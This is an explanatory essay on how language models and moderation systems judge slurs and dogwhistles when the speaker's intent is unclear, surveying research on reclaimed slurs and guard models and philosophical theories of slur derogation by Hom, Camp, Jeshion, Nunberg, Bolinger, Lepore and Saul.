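# How Language Models Should Judge Offensiveness When Speaker Intent Is Ambiguous

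## What a model has to judge and what it cannot see

Offensive language insults, degrades or wounds people, and much of it is aimed at groups defined by race, nationality, religion, sex or sexual orientation. Websites have long used software to find it, and older programs gave each text a toxicity score. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective API, one of the best known of these programs, is being phased out and that platforms are replacing it with large language models. Language models also encounter offensive words outside moderation, in private chats and in drafts that people ask them to write. In all these settings, the same words can be an attack, a quotation or a greeting between friends, and telling which often requires knowing something about the speaker that the text does not contain.

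### Basic terms

A slur is a word that conventionally disparages people for belonging to a group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* uses "boche", an old slur for a German, as one of its examples. "Franz is a boche" and "Franz is German" pick out the same man, and "German" is the slur's neutral counterpart, the ordinary word for the same group. The slur adds derogation, something done or said against its target, and theories of slurs disagree about where that derogation comes from. (Three slurs still in active use come up often below in short form: the n-word for Black people, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women.)

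"Franz is a boche" uses the slur, while "'Boche' has five letters" only mentions it, because the sentence is about the word rather than Franz. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) adopt a definition that also counts reported speech as mention in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They focus on counterspeech, a reply that challenges a hostile remark and often has to repeat it to answer it.

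A reclaimed use is a non-derogatory use of a slur by members of the group it was aimed at, as when Black friends use the n-word as a term of camaraderie. Outsiders now also use "queer" without derogating anyone, in phrases such as "queer studies".

A dogwhistle is an expression with an innocent public reading and a second message that only some hearers catch, and it doesn't need to contain a slur. The standard example in Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, is "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to a few. The innocent reading gives speakers deniability because they can claim to have meant only "worldly" if anyone objects.

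A filter can misjudge an ambiguous text in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it judges an inoffensive text offensive, for example by removing a reading list for a queer studies course. It makes a miss when it lets an offensive text through, such as a rant about "cosmopolitans" from someone who means Jews.

### Three jobs, three kinds of evidence

A model may have to label someone else's post, answer a user's message, or write text of its own. The evidence of intent differs a good deal across these tasks.

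A model labelling text often has only a single sentence to go on. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, put people in much the same position. They gave 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities a total of 300 posts containing the n-word, f-word or b-word, without the author's profile picture, follower network or other users' reactions. Because the annotators could not tell who had written a post, the researchers asked them to decide whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech, first supposing that a member of the group had written it and then that an outsider had. Their answers changed depending on the supposed author. Annotators from the same community could also disagree about what a post meant. One took a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense, and they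 labelled its context differently.

A platform could give the model information beyond the sentence. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed slurs in which teams working on Italian and Spanish posts could add the author's biography. Of the systems entered both with and without biographies, more than half did worse with them, and the biggest gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. One team blamed generic entries such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". The result suggests that a profile is a poor substitute for knowing the author, but it doesn't show that identity is irrelevant, because most of these systems were fairly small models fine-tuned on little data.

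The conversation around a user's message can help a model judge intent. If someone pastes in a great-grandfather's letter from 1916 and asks what "boche" means, the request shows whose word it is and why the user has brought it up. If the request didn't make this clear, the model could ask, which a labelling system usually can't do. But the user controls what goes into the conversation, and the model can't check a statement like "I'm gay, so I can say this."

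Chat also requires a different judgement from moderation. WildGuard, a labelling model designed mainly for exchanges between users and language models, gives yes-or-no labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. It has no label for whether a slur is derogatory. When Chance and Chang ran WildGuard on standalone social media posts, which are not requests, it flagged every reclaimed use of a slur.

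When the model writes, the main evidence is the instruction. The model produces the words itself, so the uncertainty is about the requester's purpose and the eventual readers. A novelist who wants dialogue for a French soldier in the trenches has supplied a purpose and a fictional speaker for "boche", while a request for a slogan against "the cosmopolitan elite" supplies neither. The slogan could convey the hostile meaning even if nobody intended it. Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, describes unintentional dogwhistles, coded phrases that people repeat without knowing the code and with the same effect as the original. Saul was writing about human speakers, but the worry also applies to models because, as Mendelsohn and colleagues point out, dogwhistles may be in the text on which developers train them.

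### Guard models and prompted policies

Two kinds of system can do the labelling. A guard model is a language model trained to label text as permitted or harmful under a set policy, and *LPG* (2026) describes the usual sort as a lightweight classifier with a fixed list of harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has fourteen, including a hate category for content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that this definition, read faithfully, should not cover reclaimed uses of slurs. A general model has had no such training, so the operator writes a policy in ordinary language and puts it in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Anyone with access can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while changing a guard model's categories may take new training.

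The distinction between the two has become less clear. According to *DynaGuard* (2025), the original Llama Guard can take new categories through its prompt, but it generalizes poorly outside matters related to toxicity. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a guard with a built-in policy of more than 80 fine-grained risk types that the operator can narrow, extend or replace at run time. The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) receives its policy as an ordered list of rules, kept apart from the untrusted text it has to assess, and identifies the rules that the text breaks. Chance and Chang compared four moderation systems with four general models and found that being built for moderation explained little about how a system handled reclaimed slurs. Whether the policy was in the prompt did matter, because only systems with a prompted policy could be steered by rewording it. But even if an operator writes "allow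 reclaimed uses", the model still has no way of knowing who is posting.

### Four things that "offensive" runs together

Chance and Chang wrote in the instructions for their models that "derogatory" and "offensive" are not synonyms. One can further distinguish what the speaker intended, what derogation the words carry, what offence hearers take, and what harm follows later. These often occur together, as when someone shouts a slur at a stranger, but each can occur without the other three.

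Bolinger observes in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* that any phrase can be used to offend if the intention is clear, and gives the example of addressing a lover by a formal title. If the speaker means to wound but the lover takes it for a game and laughs, there is hurtful intent without derogatory words, offence or harm.

A slur can derogate people without offending anyone. Someone who says, "I love boches; they are my favourite people on Earth," still derogates Germans, even if the only listener uses the same word and takes no offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same sentence with a slur for Italians and concludes that the speaker's affection does not stop the word from being derogatory. It also says that the n-word derogates Black people when used at a Ku Klux Klan rally, although none are there to hear it. Ordinary listeners do not accept that a speaker can make a slur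 harmless by announcing a private definition, which counts against the view that a word means whatever its speaker intends.

Offence without derogation is easier to find. In one post collected by Chance and colleagues, the writer says that smoking twenty cigarettes at once is insanity, using a British and Australian slang word for a cigarette that is also a short form of a homophobic slur. An American reader might well be offended, although the writer intended no offence and the sentence derogates nobody. Jeshion (2026) discusses a wider class of such cases, in which a word merely looks or sounds like a slur. Mentioning a slur also causes offence. Stojnić and Lepore (2026) stress that merely uttering one is often taboo, whatever the speaker is trying to do.

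Bolinger also distinguishes between actual, warranted and rational offence. Offence is actual if some hearer takes it, warranted if it is morally justified, and rational if the hearer's evidence supports it. On Bolinger's account, when a speaker uses a slur without knowing that it is one, the people addressed are perfectly rational to take offence, but the offence is in some sense unwarranted, as they might agree once they learn of the speaker's ignorance. The American reader of the cigarette post may be in the same position. The distinction matters for what a model should predict, because a model trained on people's reactions has mostly learned to predict whether someone will be offended, rather than whether they would be right to be.

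The least intuitive case is harm without a slur, offence or intent. Saul recounts an experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley, who asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons or on antipoverty programmes. One randomly chosen group read about "violent criminals", the other about "violent inner city criminals". Racial attitudes had no relation to the answers in the first group, but in the second, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people leaned towards prisons and people with more liberal racial attitudes leaned away from them. The question contains no slur, respondents had nothing obvious to be offended by, and an interviewer could ask it without intending anything. The experiment measured only answers, so the harm comes later, in whatever votes and sentences follow when a phrase brings prejudice to bear on policy.

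### Five ambiguities

Most of the hard cases involve at least one of five uncertainties, and they differ in whether more text would help.

**Use or mention.** "Jews are born greedy" is hate speech, but "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" answers it using the same words. Gligorić and colleagues give this example. In 1,826 pairs of hateful or misleading statements and replies to them, they found that the longest shared phrase averaged 3.44 words, enough to defeat filters that look for phrases. Online writers also often omit the quotation marks that would signal a mention. Even so, this is probably the easiest of the five to resolve, because the evidence (here, "the charge that") tends to be in the text.

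**Insider or outsider.** In a Spanish post from Ferrando and colleagues' data, a user wishes good afternoon to reds, feminists and republicans, then to gay men and lesbians, using slurs for them. An outsider could write that as a sneer, and the greeting alone doesn't show whether the user is one. The missing information is in the user's biography, which includes one of the same slurs as a self-description, and the annotators judged the post a reclaimed use. But membership alone doesn't settle whether a slur is meant to offend, because members of a group can derogate one another, as Chance and Chang note.

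**Code or ordinary phrase.** In 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, attacked "the cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would have heard a complaint about well-travelled people, while others heard an attack on Jews. Mendelsohn and colleagues hold that a dogwhistle's meaning depends on the speaker, the audience and the setting as well as its wording. Their own study of racial dogwhistles in a century of US congressional speeches reflects this, since they counted every occurrence of the listed phrases and did not try to separate coded uses from literal ones.

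A speaker may use a coded phrase without knowing the code. George W. Bush used to declare his opposition to *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that no Black person could be a US citizen. Opponents of abortion, who often cite that ruling in their arguments, understood him to be on their side. Saul imagines a left-wing rival who has never heard of the code, fears that silence will look like support for slavery, and starts denouncing the ruling too. The rival has now accidentally signalled opposition to abortion. The two candidates could use exactly the same words, and a transcript might not show which of them knew the code. Yet the rival should get an explanation of the code, while a candidate who used it knowingly should perhaps be challenged.

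A post collected by Chance and colleagues consists largely of slurs, interspersed with "durr", in the voice of a self-declared Nazi who thinks talking this way makes him "quirky". The last sentence scolds people who talk like that, which makes it clear that the post is mocking bigots. If a screenshot cut off that sentence, a reader would have to judge from tone alone whether the post was joking or earnest.

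## Theories of what makes a slur offensive

A language model that can't observe the speaker has to rely on the words, and how well that works depends on where a slur's derogation comes from. The model can find the derogation in the text if it is part of the word's meaning, but the text may help little if the derogation comes from the speaker's choice of that word or from what hearers associate with its sound. Philosophers and linguists have debated the source for a few decades and still disagree.

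### What a theory has to explain

Slurs offend even when the speaker means no harm or adds "no offence". They also offend in sentences that don't apply them to anyone. If one person says "Henrik is a boche" and another answers "No, he isn't", the second speaker denies only that Henrik is German and leaves the insult to Germans unchallenged. The question "Is Henrik a boche?" also insults Germans. This tendency of a slur's offensiveness to survive in negations, questions and reported speech is called projection. Ordinary descriptions don't behave this way, since "Henrik is not German" doesn't attribute being German to Henrik.

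Slurs don't always project, though. "My father screamed that he would never allow me to marry that boche Webster" conveys the father's feelings, not the speaker's. Camp (2014), in *The Semantics of Slurs*, borrows this example (with another slur for Germans) from the linguist Angelika Kratzer and argues that the main thing to explain is why slurs project often but not always.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even slurs for the same group differ in how offensive they are. A theory also has to allow for reclaimed uses and explain why the same word still hurts when an outsider says it.

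### Derogation as part of the meaning

The most direct explanation is that slurs offend because of what speakers assert by using them. In 2008 Christopher Hom argued that to call someone a slur is to say that they fit a stereotype and therefore deserve bad treatment. For a slur against Chinese people, that treatment included higher college admissions standards and exclusion from management. Hom and Robert May later offered a simpler version, on which "Franz is a boche" means roughly that Franz ought to be the object of negative moral evaluation because he is German. Nobody ought to be judged that way for being German, so the sentence is false and the word "boche" applies to no one.

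Part of the theory's appeal is moral, since it implies that bigots are wrong about the facts as well as cruel. It also explains how people can say "He's German, but he's not a boche" and be understood. The sentence would be a contradiction if "German" and "boche" meant the same thing.

Negation is a problem for Hom and May's theory that slurs apply to no one. If no one is a boche, "Henrik is not a boche" is true and shouldn't offend anybody. Hom and May answer that a speaker who uses the word implies that it applies to someone. *The Social Life of Slurs* (Nunberg 2016) reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jesse Rappaport, in which a parent says "There are no monsters in the closet" without believing in monsters. Rappaport also imagines a concentration camp commandant who testifies, using a slur for Jews, that he never killed any. On Hom and May's theory this could not be perjury,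 because the slur applies to no one.

Camp similarly argues that a slur, whatever else it does, seems to pick out the same people as its neutral counterpart. If a bigot says that there are 26 boches in a burning building, a rescuer learns that 26 Germans need help.

### Derogation alongside the meaning

Many theorists divide what a slur communicates into two parts. On this view, "Franz is a boche" is true if Franz is German, and the derogation is a separate part of the message that remains even when the sentence is negated.

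Philippe Schlenker treats the derogatory part of a slur's meaning as a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted. "John quit smoking" and "John has not quit smoking" both presuppose that John used to smoke. Similarly, "boche" would presuppose that the speaker believes Germans to be despicable. This explains why the insult survives negation and why it is awkward to answer. Replying "That's false" to "Franz is a boche" disputes only whether Franz is German, so an objector has to interrupt with something like "Hey, wait a minute!"

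But some sentences neutralise presuppositions without neutralising slurs. "If John used to smoke, then he quit smoking" doesn't commit the speaker to John's ever having smoked, because the "if" clause makes that only a supposition. Lepore (2024), in *Inflammatory Language*, constructs a parallel sentence for a slur, which with "boche" would be "If Germans are inferior on account of being German, then Franz is a boche." This sentence still insults Germans, even though the contempt is only supposed. A person who shouts "You boche!" also doesn't seem to be taking anything for granted. Camp points out that such a speaker often means to hurt the hearer and knows that the hearer rejects the contempt.

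Timothy Williamson compares the slur "boche" with "but". "Helen is polite but honest" and "Helen is polite and honest" are true in the same circumstances, although "but" suggests a contrast. Linguists call this a conventional implicature, a suggestion that comes with the word and has no effect on whether the sentence is true. For Williamson, "boche" adds the suggestion that Germans tend to be cruel. Christopher Potts has a related theory that words like "damn" convey the speaker's heightened emotion, and others have applied it to slurs. Conventional implicatures persist when the word is placed in almost any larger construction, such as a negation or a question, and the offensiveness of slurs seems to persist in the same way.

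It is hard to say what a slur suggests. "John is tall but fast, and there's no contrast between height and speed" sounds incoherent because the second half denies the contrast that "but" conveys. By contrast, Lepore finds nothing incoherent in using a slur and then professing respect for the group. Nunberg argues that if cruelty were part of the meaning of "boche", "The boches are cruel" should sound redundant, and it doesn't. Heightened emotion is no better a candidate, because bigots can use slurs quite calmly among themselves.

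Camp also objects that if "boche" and "German" differ only in what they suggest, a bigot and a non-bigot who both take Franz to be German believe exactly the same thing. Williamson accepts this and concludes that thinking pejoratively amounts to communicating silently with oneself. Camp replies that bigots choose their words because of how they already think, which seems right.

### Contempt

Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, puts an attitude where Williamson put a suggestion. A slur used as a weapon has three components:

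- It designates the same group as its neutral counterpart.
- It expresses contempt for the group's members because they belong to it.
- It identifies them, in that the speaker treats membership as what fundamentally defines the target as a person.

Only the first component affects whether the sentence is true. "Franz is a boche" works like "Franz is a German" said with a sneer.

The best evidence for this view is a case that separates derogation from offence. Two homophobic friends are alone with a man they believe to be gay, and one of them calls him the f-word. The man barely understands English, has never heard the word, and will never meet anyone else who has associations with it. Nobody takes offence or ever could, yet the speaker has derogated him. A theory that relies entirely on taboos or hearers' reactions has no obvious way to explain the derogation.

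One objection to the view that slurs express contempt is that people can combine them with praise. Jeshion replies that contempt means looking down on someone, which has no particular feel, can coexist with admiration, and can go unnoticed by the person who does it. A bigot who says that boches make splendid engineers can therefore still be expressing contempt. But Jeshion does not think "You are a boche. I love boches!" is coherent when the speaker is using the slur as a weapon, and considers it a ludicrous attempt at deniability.

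Part of the dispute depends on judgements about how odd certain sentences sound, and the people making them are mostly academics who never use slurs. Nunberg calls such judgements "unacknowledged ethnographic hypotheses", meaning guesses about how other people talk. This is a good reason not to base a theory on them alone.

### The speaker's choice of word

Nunberg argues that derogation is not part of a slur's meaning, and that "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". On his account, "Boche" means only "German", but it is the word for Germans among people who look down on them, and a speaker who pointedly chooses it sides with those people.

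Other word choices work the same way. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* quoted a dean as saying that junior scholars who put teaching before research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Ain't" means the same as "isn't", but the dean's use of it implied that the point was too obvious to need expertise.

The theory is good at explaining slurs that their users think are compliments. American hipsters and hippies in the 1950s and 1960s had a slang word for Black people that the novelist Ken Kesey called a "term of endearment", but many Black people found it condescending. This is hard to describe as a rule about the word's meaning, because people can hardly follow a rule to condescend without realising it. On Nunberg's account, everyone understood that the word evoked the hipsters' romantic picture of Black life, but they disagreed about whether that picture was fair.

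However, speakers can usually cancel an implication that arises from conversation, and adding "not that I despise Germans" doesn't cancel what "boche" implies. Nunberg replies that implications arising from the manner of speaking are typically hard to cancel. The dean, for example, could hardly have taken back the folksiness of "ain't".

Bolinger also starts from the choice of word, but treats it as evidence about the speaker's attitudes. Choosing "boche" over "German" signals contempt if people generally associate only the first word with contempt, and the speaker knows this and is free to use either word. The signal is strongest when almost everyone who uses the word is contemptuous. Word choice can also signal a positive attitude. Bolinger observes that saying "cisgendered" signals sympathy with transgender people, because few people without that sympathy choose the word.

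A speaker who quotes someone exactly doesn't choose the words, so the quotation signals little. Bolinger extends the point to films. *42*, about the baseball player Jackie Robinson, contains the n-word 46 times, 30 of them in a re-enactment of real heckling, and its language caused little controversy. *Django Unchained* contains it 110 times, and many viewers thought the director, Quentin Tarantino, used it flippantly. On this account, *42* needed the word, while *Django Unchained* may not have.

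On one theory, how much offence it is rational to take depends on how bad the attitudes associated with the slur are and how likely the speaker is to endorse them. This theory comes closest to a language model's own situation, since a model can only estimate a speaker's intentions from evidence.

However, not every slur has a neutral counterpart. One British slur lumps together dark-skinned foreigners from several regions, and no ordinary word covers just those people. When a language lacks a neutral alternative, Bolinger suggests that hearers take offence at something else, such as the contempt the speaker's community is known for. Antony (2025) objects instead, in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, that word choice in general reveals things about speakers, so the theory doesn't pick out anything special about slurs.

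### Perspectives and taboos

In Camp's theory, a speaker who uses a slur does two things at once. Someone who says "Franz is a boche" says that Franz is German and also endorses a perspective, a way of thinking about Germans that sets them apart and treats being German as their essence. Either act can be the main one. When someone shouts "You boche!" at a man everybody knows to be German, the main point is the perspective. When someone says "Get two boches to clean up the yard", the main point is the hiring.

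This flexibility helps explain the exceptions to projection. In "He's German, but he's not a boche", nobody doubts his nationality, so the negation has to apply to the perspective. In reports, the perspective can belong to the person quoted or to the person reporting, because people usually report speech to convey someone's state of mind. Camp concedes that the theory predicts little without detailed knowledge of the conversation. A judge given a single sentence lacks that knowledge and can't invent it, as a philosopher can when making up an example.

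Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore held that slurs mean the same as their neutral counterparts and offend because people have prohibited them. This explains why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks, where its meaning should be inactive, because a ban on a word can apply wherever the word appears. But the theory seems to reverse cause and effect, since people presumably banned slurs because they were offensive. Camp adds that a swear word used in the wrong company makes one embarrassed for the speaker, while being the target of a slur feels threatening.

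Lepore has since given up the prohibition view, partly because other taboos work differently. Saying the sacred name of God breaks a taboo, but the name isn't a slur. The Russian Empire banned several languages, including Ukrainian and Polish, and their words didn't become slurs either.

### The case against pejorative meaning

Lepore's current position is more radical. Stojnić and Lepore's *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (2025) summarises their book *Inflammatory Language*, which argues that no theory of pejorative content can succeed, whatever the content is and however the word conveys it. They give four main arguments.

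Existing theories tend to define every slur with the same formula, changing only the group it targets, so all slurs for women come out with the same meaning. But these slurs differ in how offensive they are, and competent speakers who understand all of them still argue about which is worse.

Critics of theories that explain a slur's offensiveness by its content also argue that a speaker can use the slur and coherently deny the proposed content, as in "Franz is a boche, and I have nothing but respect for Germans". The sentence is still offensive, so they conclude that the content can't be what makes the slur offensive.

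Quotation is a further problem because a strong slur can still offend when quoted. Quoting a word normally keeps it from expressing its usual meaning, so "'Ouch' is an English word" doesn't express pain.

Their most distinctive evidence comes from cases in which nobody used or even mentioned a slur, only something that resembled one. An instructor discussing filler words such as "um" gave a Mandarin example that sounds like the n-word, and students were outraged even though the instructor had first explained which word was coming. In Australia, a doughnut company apologised after it replaced letters in "congratulations" with pictures of doughnuts, which left a string that matched a racial slur.

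Stojnić and Lepore conclude that a slur is offensive because its articulation, meaning its sound or spelling, has gathered bad associations over time. For example, Chinese writers could spell the name of the Yao people with a character containing the symbol for "beast", which was offensive even though the name sounded the same however they wrote it. The theory also explains why asterisks make a slur less offensive without changing which word it is.

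Several replies appeared in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2026), in an issue dated 2025. Jeshion objects that Stojnić and Lepore expect a single mechanism to explain everything. A theorist could say that contempt explains derogation, that a broken taboo explains offence at quotations, and that people sometimes react to a harmless word because it sounds like a harmful one. Jeshion's own theory already includes taboos, stereotypes and histories of oppression as sources of offence. Jeshion also says that outrage over words that sound like slurs is exceptionally rare except with the n-word, which makes it an odd foundation for a general theory.

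This seems a good answer to the arguments from quotation and resemblance. It doesn't address the argument from denial, for which Jeshion relies on the account of contempt. It also doesn't settle when an added mechanism explains something and when it merely rescues a theory. Jeshion agrees that adding mechanisms "willy-nilly" is unacceptable but doesn't offer full rules for when to add them.

In *Inflammatory Content*, Hom (2025) argues that a theory of content can answer all of Stojnić and Lepore's criticisms, and that their alternative is under-specified and overly ambitious. In *Articulations and associations*, Stone (2025) agrees that articulations matter, especially to the causal and social power of language, but thinks the explanation should also include prohibitions and associations with whole words.

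### Speakers who don't know the word is a slur

Antony agrees with Stojnić and Lepore that derogation isn't part of a slur's meaning. Her further reason is that people can learn and use a slur without knowing that it is one. A neighbour once told Antony and her Jewish husband about beating down a price, using a verb formed from the word "Jew". Mid-sentence, he connected the verb with Jewish people for the first time, and he apologised profusely.

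Some white eight-year-olds at a summer camp where Antony worked made a different mistake. When they were angry with Antony, who is also white, they shouted the n-word, apparently thinking it was a general insult.

These cases are hard for the view that anyone who uses a slur expresses contempt. Jeshion can reply that the theory covers people who use the word with full understanding, which the neighbour didn't have. Hom can reply that the linguistic community fixes what a slur means, so a speaker can say something derogatory without knowing it. Antony's examples therefore refute neither theory, but they show how little a slur may reveal about the person who used it. Antony doesn't excuse such speakers, and thinks that at some point people become responsible for knowing which words are slurs.

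Antony holds that a slur is a word with a certain history. Typically, outsiders gave the group the name while oppressing or dominating it, and people who approve of that oppression kept using the name. Hearers take offence because they recognise the word and its history. The sound matters because hearers identify the word by it.

An old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supports this. A New York policeman stopped him for smoking and said that if he let Morgenbesser get away with it, he would have to let everyone get away with it. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The policeman heard an obscenity and took him to the station. A colleague explained Kant's ethics, and the police released Morgenbesser, apparently because they now knew which word he had said.

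That works less well for the Mandarin example, where the instructor had told the students which word was coming. But Antony has a case that is awkward for Stojnić and Lepore too. If a friend tells you that someone called you "a you-know-what", you may well be hurt even though nobody has pronounced the slur.

### How reclamation works

Jeshion argues that a reclaimed slur acquires a second meaning. For example, "queer" was used mainly as a slur for most of the twentieth century. Activists began reclaiming it in the late 1980s, and it now has a neutral meaning as well as the derogatory one.

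Jeshion's earlier paper, *Pride and Prejudiced* (2020), distinguishes pride reclamation from insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, members of a group use the slur publicly to show that they aren't ashamed of what it names, and the new sense can become available to everyone, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, they use it among themselves for solidarity or affection, and outsiders still can't use it that way, as with the n-word. This matters to a judge because whether a use can be neutral still depends on the speaker's identity after insular reclamation, but not after successful pride reclamation.

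Bolinger describes reclamation as the dilution of a signal. As more people use a slur without contempt, the word becomes weaker evidence that any given speaker feels contempt. Reclamation is complete when a speaker is at least as likely to mean the word positively as to hold objectionable attitudes. Other evidence of intent then matters more, so "queer" can still be deeply offensive from someone who is clearly homophobic. Disuse also weakens the signal, which is how Bolinger explains why "boche" now sounds almost quaint.

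Claudia Bianchi and Katherine Ritchie explain more fully why insiders can use a reclaimed slur in ways outsiders can't. Bianchi compares reclaimed uses to irony because insiders echo the bigot's word to mock the bigot. This comparison fits the defiant early stages of reclamation better than established uses such as "queer studies". Ritchie argues that a reclaimed slur works partly like "we", in that it refers to a group that includes the speaker, so an outsider can't use it in that sense.

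Valtonen starts from the inferences a slur permits. "Hans is a Boche" invites the conclusion that Germans are cruel, so the word both insults its targets and distorts what people believe. Reclaiming the word is a way to challenge that distortion.

Stojnić and Lepore point out that a slur's pronunciation or spelling sometimes changes when it is reclaimed. Black speakers who use the n-word among themselves often drop the final "r", and people debate whether that version is less offensive. If a slur offends because of its articulation, that would explain why a new articulation has a different effect. But outsiders offend with either version. Antony argues that when an insider and an outsider make the same sound, only the hearer's knowledge of who is speaking can explain the different reactions.

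### Four sentences from an unknown speaker

Suppose a judge reads four sentences and knows nothing about the speakers except that the fourth speaker is German. "Boche" is less offensive now than it was in 1916, so the examples assume it is as offensive as it was then. Where a theorist hasn't discussed a given type of sentence, the entry is an extrapolation.

| Theory | "He is a boche" | "He is not a boche" | "She called him a boche" | "We boches stick together" | Missing fact that could change the verdict |
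|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hom and May: meaning | Derogatory and false | True; insulting only by implication | She said something derogatory | Derogatory, unless the word has a second meaning | What the word means in the speaker's community |
| Schlenker: presupposition | Takes contempt for granted | Takes it for granted too | The contempt may be hers alone | Takes contempt for granted, unless the meaning has changed | Whether the speaker is quoting |
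| Williamson and Potts: implicature | Adds a slight or hostile feeling | Adds the same | The reporter's slight by default | Adds the slight, unless the convention has changed | Whose attitude the sentence conveys |
| Jeshion: contempt | Expresses contempt | Expresses contempt | Hers if the reporter is quoting; may still offend | Harmless if a reclaimed sense exists | Whether the speaker understands the word |
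| Nunberg: affiliation | Sides with people who despise Germans | Sides with them | Depends on who chose the word | Probably defiant or joking | Which word is normal in the speaker's circle |
| Bolinger: choice of word | Strong evidence of contempt | Strong evidence | Weak evidence if the word is clearly hers | Weak evidence | Whether the speaker knew the associations and had a free choice |
| Camp: two acts | Endorses a demeaning perspective | Usually endorses it | The perspective is hers or the reporter's | Probably subverts the perspective | What the conversation was about |
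| Anderson and Lepore: prohibition | Breaks a taboo | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it, unless insiders are exempt | Whether the hearers' community bans the word |
| Stojnić and Lepore: articulation | Likely to sting | Likely to sting | Likely to sting | May sting or show solidarity | Who will hear it, and their associations |
| Antony: history | Likely to offend | Likely to offend | Likely to offend, but differently | Needs separate treatment | Whether hearers recognise the word; for blame, whether the speaker did |

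The theories mostly agree about the first two sentences. A judge can usually treat "He is not a boche" as offensive without choosing between the theories, unless the context shows that the speaker is rejecting the word itself. "She called him a boche" is harder, because the judge has to work out whether the slur is the speaker's word or hers, and then decide whether repeating it was itself wrong.

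Theories that agree a sentence is offensive can disagree about what it shows about the speaker. Bolinger treats "He is a boche" as strong evidence of contempt, though the speaker's ignorance can defeat that evidence. Stojnić and Lepore hold that the word's sting by itself shows nothing about anyone's attitude. A judge can therefore say with some confidence that the sentence is likely to insult Germans, but with much less confidence that its author despises them.

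Whether "We boches stick together" is offensive depends almost entirely on whether the speaker is German. A philosopher can stipulate that, but a model judging a real message would have only the word "we" as evidence, and someone mocking Germans by pretending to be one would write the same sentence.

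## Theories of dogwhistles and deniable speech

A judge can check a text against a list of slurs, but a list of dogwhistles would include many words with ordinary uses, such as "welfare", "inner city" and "cosmopolitan". Philosophers and linguists disagree about how these words produce a hostile effect. Some argue that the choice of words is evidence about the speaker, and others that the effect depends mostly on what the audience already believes.

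### Codes that hearers notice and codes that they don't

Saul classifies dogwhistles by whether the target audience notices them (overt or covert) and by whether the speaker intends them.

An overt dogwhistle sends its target audience a message that they consciously recognise. In the 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary uplifting political rhetoric, while fundamentalist Christians recognised a favourite phrase for the power of Christ. Saul thinks they could have taken Bush to be talking about Christ's power, or just to be showing that he was one of them. When Saul presented this example in the US, some Christians thought the first reading was right and others thought it would be heresy, so even people who know a code can disagree about what it conveys. The name "overt"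 is slightly confusing because most of the public misses the message, and Saul uses the clearer term "overt code dogwhistle" in *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024).

A covert dogwhistle influences people who don't notice it. This stretches the usual definition of a dogwhistle, because nobody has to recognize a second message. Saul's main example comes from the 1988 presidential campaign, when George H. W. Bush's side attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a furlough program that let prisoners out for short periods. William Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder, had escaped while on furlough, raped a woman and stabbed her companion. The campaign's advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed Horton's photograph. It also called him "Willie", although Khoo notes in *Code words in political discourse* (2017) that even his family called him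 William.

Dukakis had been well ahead in the polls and fell sharply while the advertisement was in the news. He began to recover after Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, called it racist. Polls move for many reasons, so the survey data that the political scientist Tali Mendelberg analysed are better evidence. The more of the advertisement racially resentful voters saw, the more likely they were to favour Bush, and this link weakened after Jackson spoke. The advertisement didn't make anyone more resentful, so it seems to have made existing attitudes matter more to the vote, much as "inner city" did in the question about prisons.

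Mendelberg argues that most white Americans no longer wanted to think of themselves as racist, so they resisted the appeal once they recognised it as racial. Saul therefore compares covert dogwhistles to deception, which also fails if the audience recognises the intention behind it, so pointing out a covert dogwhistle can be enough to disarm it. But this depends on the audience objecting to racial appeals, and since Donald Trump's rise, Saul has been less sure that a more open one would fail.

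### Passing on a code without knowing it

The Horton advertisement ran briefly in a small area. It reached the rest of the country because news programmes kept replaying it in reports on crime or negative campaigning. Saul sees no reason to think that most of these journalists meant to stir up racial feeling, but the replays affected viewers in the same way as the original. Saul calls such replays "amplifier dogwhistles".

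Amplifiers, who repeat a dogwhistle without intending its effect, show that words can do harm even when the speaker didn't mean them to. A campaign manager and a reporter who show the same thirty seconds of film to similar audiences do similar damage, but only the campaign manager intends it. Saul considers treating the inventor of a code as the real speaker whenever someone repeats it, but rejects the idea because people who repeat things are still agents. On Saul's view, they aren't responsible for the original dogwhistle, but they are accountable for the effects of their own words and should pay attention to those effects.

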